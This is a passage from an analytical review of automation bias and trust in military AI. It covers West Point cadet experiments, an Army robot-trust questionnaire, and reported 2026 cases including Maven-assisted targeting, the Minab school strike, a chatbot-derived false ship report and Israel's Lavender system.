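Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, however good those answers are. For example, if a cadet is right 80 per cent of the time, only she will be right on 40 per cent of trials and only the AI will be right on 10 per cent, so they will disagree on half. The advice should therefore have contradicted the first answer on about 262 of the 524 trials, but the paper reports 516.

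| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the design | 524 | 1,560 |
| Expected if the AI had to contradict the first answer | 262 | 780 |
| Counted in the paper | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice (about half) | 8% | 18% |
| Did not change to follow correct advice | 229 | 718 |
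| As a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice (about half) | 89% | 90% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for automation bias. The lower set divides the errors by all the trials, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The higher set comes from a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice. It predicts rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, close to the simple shares in the table. The higher figures are the better ones to quote, and the cadets' rate is still less than half of the public's.

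A more serious problem is that the aversion rates probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If they do, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same answer from the AI and kept hers would count as having rejected correct advice. The paper's appendix does not settle whether these trials were included, but the number of trials suggests that they were. Otherwise, the AI would have had to contradict almost every first answer, which is hard to believe.

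The practice scores allow a rough correction. The cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. If they did equally well on the easier trials, the AI would have correctly contradicted them about 59 times. They changed their answers 29 times, so they would have rejected correct advice about half the time. The public scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, and the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80 per cent. By this estimate, the cadets were much less averse to the AI than the public was, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted before they looked at the data. But the experimental trials were harder than the practice rounds, so the true rates can only be calculated from the participants' actual first answers.

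The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often participants changed their answers. It reports that cadets did so in 14 per cent of trials and the public in 23 per cent, but elsewhere gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent.

"Aversion" may also be the wrong word. When there are two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. A participant who ignored it completely would have lost nothing on average, yet would have received the highest possible score for algorithm aversion. Participants did not know how bad the advice was, so some who rejected it may have distrusted it, while others may just have been sure of what they saw. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the two.

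### Why the cadets did better

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. But five practice rounds measure a person's skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have been incomplete.

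Another possible explanation is education, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. In a two-question quiz on AI, 14 per cent of the cadets got both answers right, compared with 0.28 per cent of the original 9,000 adults. Yet participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for their group. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, better-informed participants within each group should also have followed wrong advice less often.

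Defense One (2026) credited training in its headline about the study. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely cause but say they cannot prove it. The groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, and 72 per cent were men. The public came from nine countries and were mostly women. Far more of the cadets were studying science or engineering. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots became widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft's wings does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but people's willingness to change it on an AI's advice could well have shifted in three years.

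Attitudes toward AI explain even less. On an overall measure of trust in AI, from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet one group was misled by wrong advice twice as often as the other. Overall trust did not predict who followed wrong advice either, although it did make a difference in the survey of 9,000 people, where small effects are easier to detect. The groups differed more on particular questions. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers, and they tended to disagree that it is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree. Ranes and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between trust and use in Army aviators, with different questions and a different task.

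Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. All the advisers were right half the time, so the cadets were responding to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, which would require the well-tested advisers to have been more accurate. Relying on such descriptions is usually sensible outside an experiment, but it also means that a manufacturer's exaggerated claims might mislead cadets more than civilians, much as the word "expert" made people less critical in Spain and Bliss's experiment.

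The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people are misled by the absence of advice, because participants who got no advice could not revise their answers. For an air-defence operator, who may watch a screen for hours before anything happens, these errors matter at least as much as following a wrong label.

### A questionnaire for soldiers with robots

Most of the questionnaires researchers give to military participants were not written for them. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the data behind the standard questionnaires came mainly from civilians or from young personnel with little military experience. An infantryman's answer to a general question about whether a system is reliable does not show whether he would let an armed robot guard his flank.

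In 2023 the Pentagon established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy before troops receive them. Mezzacappa and colleagues, at an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, did the center's work on AI-enabled weapons. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
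|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with those that the Army expects to have in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone, watched them in action and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual exercise | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried systems from different vendors in mock battles over three weeks |
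| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

During the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon filled in trust questionnaires before and after training on an armed drone, and again after missions at two levels of command. These repeated measurements partly address Hoffman's complaint that researchers treat trust as a fixed state. The researchers also lived alongside soldiers for a month, and attached cameras and audio recorders to the soldiers' uniforms and packs to record what they said and did with the equipment.

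Distrust of machines may be justified, and any soldiers who trusted them less after the live-fire event had good reason. The drone users' part of the event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to adjust the weapon's sights and complete a practice round.

Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire with advice from a major and a sergeant first class who had long experience of military schools. Many questions asked soldiers to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier relies on in combat. They covered tasks such as staying concealed, avoiding fratricide, providing covering fire and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision.

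The questionnaire did not work well at first. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. If a questionnaire measures trust, each group should make sense as a part of trust. Three of the four groups had a clear theme: whether the device works and follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of favourable questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust.

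They suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. An invented example is "I trust the drone to find and attack the enemy", which a soldier who trusts the drone's camera but fears its bombs cannot answer properly. The sample may also have been too small. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, and with so few people, the groups can change a good deal from one sample to the next.

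The comparison with a comrade may also be misleading. Soldiers trust a battle buddy partly because the buddy cares whether they live, a kind of trust that Balis and O'Neill had set aside when they wrote about machines. Soldiers might therefore always prefer the buddy and still rely on the drone for the jobs it does well.

In 2025 Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing their recordings, and their paper gives no trust scores or results on reliance. In the virtual exercise, they measured how much soldiers relied on the equipment and asked the same soldiers about trust, so they should be able to compare the two.

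## 2023 to 2026: AI targeting support in wartime use

American staff officers were using AI to prepare air strikes while Army researchers were still working out how to ask infantrymen about armed robots. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, including an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The officers were using the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract.

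### From a sensor to a strike

Maven is a decision support system. Going by the description in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), its work between a sensor and a strike falls into five steps:

1. Detect. Software picks out possible targets in satellite and drone images, such as a missile launcher parked under trees.
2. Fuse. It shows the images on one screen with radar data and intercepted signals, so an officer can see that the launcher and a suspicious radio transmission are in the same field.
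3. Nominate. The launcher becomes a proposed target with coordinates.
4. Rank. The system orders the proposals by importance and suggests weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did some of the ranking and drafted legal justifications for the strikes.
5. Approve. A person decides whether to strike.

The first two steps involve acquiring and analysing information, and the next two involve choosing what to do. The officer at the last step sees a ranked list that may be based on a mistake made in the first step.

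A fixed site, such as a naval base that intelligence agencies have had on file for years, can go straight from a database to the list of proposed targets without being detected on the day of an attack. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed sites that analysts have already identified.

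Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the paper that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Neither figure is much use for judging a particular recommendation. An officer would also need to know whether most of the errors are launchers the software missed or lorries it labelled as launchers, since only the second kind of error puts a wrong target on the list.

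The best-known figure for the labour Maven saves comes from a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A US Army corps estimated that about 20 people using the system could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps used Maven in exercises, whereas the earlier cell worked in a war. The estimate also doesn't compare how often the two made errors.

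If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each handles 100 times as many, and someone who used to have an hour for each target would have 36 seconds. The actual loss of checking time is probably much smaller, because many of the 2,000 must have been collecting and passing on information that the software now gathers. But the smaller staff is an improvement only if the jobs that disappeared did not include catching mistakes.

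Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information during the Iran campaign, and said that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. The number of targets AI suggested is less certain. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven provided hundreds of sets of coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is suspiciously close to the number that US forces hit. Neither account shows how many of those targets were new and how many had been on file for years.

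A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long officers spent on each strike, because several teams could work at once and much of the preparation came before the war.

### The school at Minab

The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

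The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March. Its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but their answers are not public. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that advisers to the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff that the findings would stay unpublished until after 3 November at the earliest. They were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The details of the inquiry given below therefore come from officials who described it to journalists, usually anonymously.

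In 2013 the school building was still part of the IRGC compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the nearby watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink.

An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool was not connected to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times later, but nobody updated the record. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. When the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Central Command, the school was still coded as a military target.

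Before the fatal school strike in Iran, the Pentagon's software for developing targets carried alerts that some Iranian records were years old and needed checking, CNN reported in July. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that commanders set these alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first and left many fixed sites unverified. A senior officer had to approve adding a flagged site to the strike list, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek account of the same report.

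US doctrine also has an optional check called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is not clear whether anyone at Central Command asked for it.

Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards." He also said that relying on outdated imagery was common, which suggests the practice predates Maven.

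A United Nations fact-finding mission is the only official body to have published a conclusion. In September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), the mission cited a failure to take feasible precautions to verify that the target was military. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but other press accounts also report the war-crime finding. The duty to verify targets applies whatever software a military uses, so the finding does not settle what part AI played.

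### What part did AI play?

In September, Bloomberg described the Pentagon inquiry in more detail. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it.

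That claim is about reliance, and accounts differ on the separate question of whether Maven recommended the school as a target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that it did. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, says the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack a school. Both can be true, since software can recommend a site that people put in its database. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, notes that a former senior defence official warned the Washington Post not to assume Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years.

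| Claim about AI's part | Where it comes from | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command used AI to help plan the campaign | Its commander | Established |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Officials describing the inquiry to Bloomberg | An investigators' finding, but unpublished |
| Maven recommended the school | Bloomberg, according to EconoTimes | Unresolved |
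| AI chose the school without human involvement | Speculation after the strike | No official account supports it |
| Old, human-made records were the main cause | Former officials and people familiar with the campaign, in Albergotti | Fits the reported findings, but does not rule out over-reliance on AI |

If the second claim is right, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound, much as a soldier might take the absence of an icon as a sign of an enemy. But CNN's sources describe nearly the reverse, saying that software gave a correct warning and commanders overrode it. The two accounts could concern different people looking at different screens. An officer using Maven may have seen nothing wrong, while a commander elsewhere approved a record that the older database had flagged. In that case, only the officer's error would fit the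 description "too much trust in AI".

Overriding the alerts may not have seemed reckless, because so many records were old. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets carried an alert and that three of those 600 had become civilian sites. Every alert would correctly mark an old record, but only one flagged target in 200 would be a civilian site. An officer who checked the first fifty would probably find no civilian sites and might come to treat the alert as a formality.

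Running a basic search on all 600 sites might still have been practical. At ten minutes each, it would have taken 100 hours, or a day's work for about a dozen people. It would have missed some civilian sites but probably caught the school, which had its own website and which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Central Command had fewer people for such work because officials had cut its civilian-harm team from ten members to one, though they later replaced a few.

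Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can. That depends on the data it is given. Software that compares recent images with old ones, or searches public maps, might well have found the school, but if it uses only the target database, it will repeat the database's mistake faster than an analyst would.

After the strike, Palantir built tools of roughly this second kind, which recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag signs that should disqualify it. The tools could prevent another strike like the one at Minab, but they also give staff a better reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike, the habit that investigators reportedly criticised. If Lyell and Coiera's review is right, people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate. A commander would therefore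 want to know how often the new tools fail to flag a school, and how often officers catch those failures.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story of 18 September, describes an error that began with AI. During the war with Iran, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and forces prepared to intercept the ship.

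The information about the ship's manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. A special operations analyst gave the problem to a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which relayed CNN's story, adds that military officials trust reports in this format.

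Officials initially trusted the report. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and called the operation off. One source said that the false report had "almost started a war", which reflects that person's judgement of how China would have responded.

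Nobody has explained why the officials looked again. They may have followed a routine check before any boarding, or one person may have had a doubt. The difference matters because a routine check would probably catch the next false report too. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately comment.

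Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who seems to have accepted a chatbot's answer, though we don't know what checks the analyst made. It is less true of the officers who planned the boarding, because they apparently did not know that a machine had produced the finding. They were trusting a colleague and a familiar format, as the crew of the Vincennes trusted the label "F-14" once a shipmate had entered it.

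Keating contrasts such cases with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 doubted a computer's warning of an American missile launch and did not pass it on. Petrov at least knew that the warning came from a computer. Labeling reports written with AI's help would give officers the same chance to doubt them, although officers could not judge from the label alone how much to doubt a report. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking the systems' output.

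Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who had studied ground troops' trust in drones, told Keating's outlet that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. Her explanation is plausible, but one case is not enough to test it. Officers have also acted on false reports that people wrote without AI, and false AI-assisted reports that nobody catches do not make the news.

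### Speed and checking

Two days before CNN's story, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their concern that targeting could happen faster than people can verify it. The military usually answers, as Cooper did, that people make the final decision.

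These positions are compatible, because Cooper was describing who decides, while the witnesses were worried about whether that person has the time and information to decide well. Gupta makes the witnesses' point more strongly in an opinion article for Stanford's student newspaper, arguing that once software has framed the situation and shortened the time to decide, a person may approve an action without really judging it. He cites a Wharton experiment in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty AI. The study concerned ordinary users of an AI assistant, so its figures may not hold for targeting officers.

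The argument for speed is that software can do the tedious work and leave people more time to think. Whether it does depends on how commanders use the time saved. Suppose a staff has 1,000 working hours and each target takes an hour to prepare. If software cuts preparation to ten minutes, the staff can still prepare 1,000 targets and spend the other 50 minutes checking each one, or it can prepare 6,000 targets with no extra checking.

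The pressure at Minab came at least partly from orders. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault at the start of the war had shortened the time for finalising targets. There can be good military reasons for such haste, since a mobile launcher may move or fire within minutes and even a fixed base can be empty by the second day. But commanders have years before a war to check a target they have known about for a decade, so haste on the first day does not explain why nobody checked the one at Minab.

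In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to spread AI through the Pentagon faster and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some of those barriers were presumably checks, though others may have been pointless. One of CNN's sources complained that there was no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or fratricide.

### Lavender and Gospel

The argument over how long people spend checking a machine's targets began with Israel's campaign in Gaza, before the Iran war. Israeli forces used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets, and one called Lavender to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. The Israeli magazine *+972* interviewed intelligence officers and reported that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions early in the Gaza war. Keating, who recounts this, adds that Lavender was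 reportedly wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

According to the magazine's sources, officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It denied using an AI system to identify militants, described its software as a tool that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

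If the magazine's sources are right, the review could hardly have worked. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of whom were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the list in under six hours. But checking that each target was a man would remove only the women and leave every civilian man on the list. More time or care would not help unless the officer also had evidence that could show the software was wrong.

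The Israeli military's reply describes what analysts were supposed to do, while the magazine's sources describe what some of them did. Both could be accurate, since rules and practice often differ under pressure. Military records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would largely settle the matter. If analysts rejected about 100 of every 1,000 targets, and mostly the right ones, the review was working, but if they rejected almost none, the official requirement for independent examination had little effect.

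As with Patriot, outsiders lack these figures for Maven, so they cannot tell whether people usually accept its bad recommendations. Partly because of secrecy, militaries rarely publish what was on an operator's screen, how often the software was wrong or how often people refused its advice. The cases that reach the press are also the ones that ended in disaster or nearly did, so they are weak evidence of how well targeting staff calibrate their trust on an ordinary day.

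### What the policy texts ask for

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, is the policy text that addresses automation bias most directly. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, can make judgements that fit the context, and are less at risk of automation bias. States should also test the systems rigorously, but the declaration does not specifically require them to test how well their operators catch the systems' mistakes.

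Other texts call for human judgement without specifying how to measure it. The Pentagon's directive, which Gupta cites, requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that AI can help people synthesise information and could reduce harm to civilians, but it warns against a person becoming a "human rubber stamp." In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. An officer who approves every recommendation in 20 seconds would arguably satisfy a rule that a human must decide but would plainly fail the Red Cross's standard, and proving that failure would require data on her decisions.

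The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons are mainly about weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. According to the militaries that use them, Maven and Lavender leave the decision to a person. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could therefore have little effect on them, even though a system whose operator approves every recommendation differs little from an autonomous one.

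The 2023 declaration covers decision support, but a state could meet its request for training with a lecture on automation bias. There is little reason to think a lecture would be enough. When Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with civilians, a background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. It would be more useful to require exercises that include known false targets, such as a school that an old record lists as a barracks, and to count how many the officers reject. Hawley and colleagues had wanted something similar for Patriot crews.

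## Why serving operators were seldom studied

An exercise with known false targets requires serving operators, and researchers have seldom had them as participants. The proposed explanations range from the difficulty of recruiting soldiers to the way armed forces buy equipment. Some would explain why nobody tested operators, while others explain only why any tests are hard to find.

### Counting the participants

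*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, published between 2000 and January 2021, on showing operators what a machine is doing and why. Nine had military settings, mostly drone operations and support for ground troops. Twelve of the 17 used non-experts, typically students or local people who took part for money or course credit. Only four used experts, who were nuclear plant operators in one study, airline pilots in another and car drivers in two. One study did not report who took part.

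At least eight of the nine military experiments tested people with no expertise in the task, and none is known to have tested serving operators. Half of the eight civilian experiments used experts, but two of those four were driving studies, and car drivers are about as easy to find as students. Without the driving studies, experts took part in two of six civilian experiments and none of the nine military ones, a difference that could well be due to chance.

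*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) covers 54 experiments on teams of people and AI. Ten were about gaming, and only seven were about aviation, the military and space combined. The search required the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it would have missed studies of "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" teams, which are common terms in defence research.

An older sample comes from a 2004 conference that the US Army's medical research command sponsored. *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004) lists 54 papers in the second volume of proceedings. Judging by titles alone, 14 have a military subject. Nine of these are in a section called "Military Applications", and five elsewhere mention weapons, cadets, the battlefield, military training or a combat drone. Five titles mention trust, overtrust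 or mistrust, and none of them is among the 14. This method would miss a trust experiment that used soldiers without saying so in its title, but it suggests that research on trust and research on military subjects rarely overlapped, even at a conference the Army sponsored.

| What was counted | Total | With a military subject | With serving operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust experiments, 2002 to 2013 (Hoff and Bashir) | 127 | 31 on combat identification | Not counted |
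| Transparency experiments, 2000 to January 2021 (van de Merwe and colleagues) | 17 | 9 | None confirmed, one at most |
| Human-AI team experiments, to April 2025 (Hughes and Habli) | 54 | 7 at most | Not counted |
| Conference papers, 2004 (Vincenzi) | 54 | 14 | 1 title mentions soldiers, 1 mentions cadets |

### Getting soldiers into a laboratory

The simplest explanation is that soldiers are hard to recruit. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) gives this as the reason experiments with military aims often use students. Researchers need a commander's consent to study operators during working hours, and may lose them if they are needed for an exercise. Bryant's Canadian project, for example, got no data from the forward air controllers because they were helping to run the exercise.

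Ethics review can also make serving operators harder to study. Researchers need commanders to help them recruit, but the more a commander encourages a study, the harder it is for a soldier to refuse. A review board therefore has good reason to ask for safeguards that a study of paid students would not need. At West Point, the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers, and 293 did not complete the survey, so most evidently felt free to ignore the request. There is less evidence that ethics review is a separate obstacle than there is for recruitment, which Kox and colleagues complain about.

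Armed forces have supplied participants when they wanted the results. The Dutch defence ministry helped Kox and colleagues find 74 people, 142 F-16 pilots answered a survey about their collision-avoidance system, and 114 soldiers took part in the Picatinny research on armed robots. In each case, a defence ministry or a military laboratory supported the researchers. Serving operators are available mostly to researchers with a sponsor inside the armed forces, and a university psychologist without one may reasonably not try to recruit them.

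Some systems have no operators yet when researchers study them. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) reports an experiment on monitoring an experimental drone swarm, a job that nobody held yet. The researchers tested 22 young men with scientific training and video game experience, reasoning that they could represent future operators. This is a fair reason for using stand-ins, and such research is most useful before the equipment is built. But crews who already fly single drones would have known more about how military missions go wrong.

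### Sixty students or twenty-two operators

Students are easy to recruit because they are nearby and numerous. For *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), researchers recruited 60 students and staff at a local university to work with an AI agent on a simulated intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance task. Participants had to have played video games for at least an hour a week at some point, and 55 reported more than five hours. The best-performing fifth earned a 25 per cent bonus.

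A larger sample lets researchers detect smaller differences. If they divide 60 students into two equal groups, they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. With 22 participants, the number of drone operators that Wilson and colleagues managed to recruit, the difference would have to be about one and a quarter standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect. Researchers can therefore get more precise results by studying students, but those results may not apply to operators.

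Cadets at military academies are a compromise, since they are nearly as easy to recruit as undergraduates. Kahn and colleagues recruited theirs through an introductory course in international relations, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a more demanding study, in which 62 cadets on a military strategy course worked for three months with a human or robot adviser on command-and-control tasks such as checking targets. Researchers can therefore use convenient samples for more than brief online tasks, but these cadets, whose average age was 19, were also students.

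The choice of participants matters less if soldiers and civilians respond to machines in the same way. Kox and colleagues tested this by running the same online experiment with 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel. Participants watched videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone searching two abandoned houses, with a small drone scouting ahead. On the second floor of each house, the drone reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then met a thief or a smoking bomb. In one house the drone stated how certain it was, for example 70 per cent. Half the participants also heard it explain its mistake and apologise.

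On a six-point scale, civilians' trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the mistake and recovered to 3.29. Military participants' trust fell from 4.19 to 2.71 and recovered to 3.43. Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. But Kox and colleagues report that among civilians, but not military participants, the stated certainty softened the fall in trust and the apology helped trust recover. Some military participants later told them that "I was wrong" is a normal thing to say in the forces but "I am sorry" is not.

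The difference between civilians and military participants may not be real. The researchers analysed each group separately, and an effect that is significant in one group and not in the other may still be about the same size in both. The softening effect accounted for 5.1 per cent of the relevant variation in trust among civilians and, judging by the published test statistics, 4.0 per cent among military participants. If it ran in the same direction in both groups, it hardly differed between them. For the apology, the figures are 7.7 and 3.1 per cent. The military participants were also all men, some as old as 49, whereas about half the civilians were men and none was over 30.

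The experiment supports using students to study broad effects, such as the loss of trust after a mistake. It can't show how well students represent operators who must decide whether to follow advice, because the participants watched videos and had nothing to decide. Skill should matter more to that decision than to those broad effects. In John Lee's experiments, people weighed their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves, and a student has little basis for confidence about identifying aircraft.

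### What secrecy hides

Researchers who cannot use a secret system have to invent a substitute. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a survey that asked researchers what studies they would run in a simulated setting, ranging from conventional military operations to defending Earth against aliens. One respondent wanted an unclassified core that military features could be added to, and thought a more game-like version could use civilians as well as soldiers. Another preferred conventional military operations but would accept participants from "undergrad students to real military members". Because anyone can play an unclassified game, researchers have less need to recruit soldiers.

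Secrecy about errors is harder to overcome. Both experiments at the Army's aeromedical laboratory used automation that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, so mistakes were common. If a real system were right 99.9 per cent of the time and gave an operator 20 alerts an hour, she would see a mistake about once every 50 hours. A laboratory that had 22 operators for an hour each could not study how they handle mistakes that rare. Records from units in the field could show this, but armed forces seldom release them.

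The aeromedical laboratory was able to test serving drone operators with a simulated aid and publish its report, so secrecy explains the shortage of field data better than it explains the shortage of experiments.

Excluding grey literature makes the neglect look worse than it is. Van de Merwe and colleagues left out technical reports, white papers and book chapters, as many systematic reviews do to avoid work that has not been peer-reviewed. A report like the one on drone operators would have been excluded even if it had been on the right subject. If the review left out just four military reports that tested serving operators, the true figure would be four of 13 military experiments instead of none of nine.

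Even open grey literature can be hard to find. The Army's cover page for the 2004 proceedings approves them for unlimited public release, but the editors' copyright notice says they are for "limited distribution to the conference attendees". The operators in obscure reports were still tested, however. Grey literature can explain why a reviewer finds few studies, and perhaps why researchers repeat old work, but not why so many open experiments used students.

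### Accidents that everyone can read about

Civil aviation publishes its accident inquiries, so researchers have real errors to study. Even Barnett and Meliza's list of problems to look for in the Army came from civil aviation research. Military findings can come late, as they did after Lieutenant White's death, or stay unpublished, as with the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike.

Yet the Vincennes and Tornado inquiries were public, and the Vincennes inquiry contained more detail about what operators saw and said than most laboratory studies do. Substantial military research on operators followed both shootdowns, but not because the inquiries were published. The Patriot project began because a general asked for help, and the Army's scientists did not need a public report to visit Fort Bliss. Public inquiries probably affect outside researchers more, because those researchers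 have no other way to learn what went wrong.

### What a requirement leaves out

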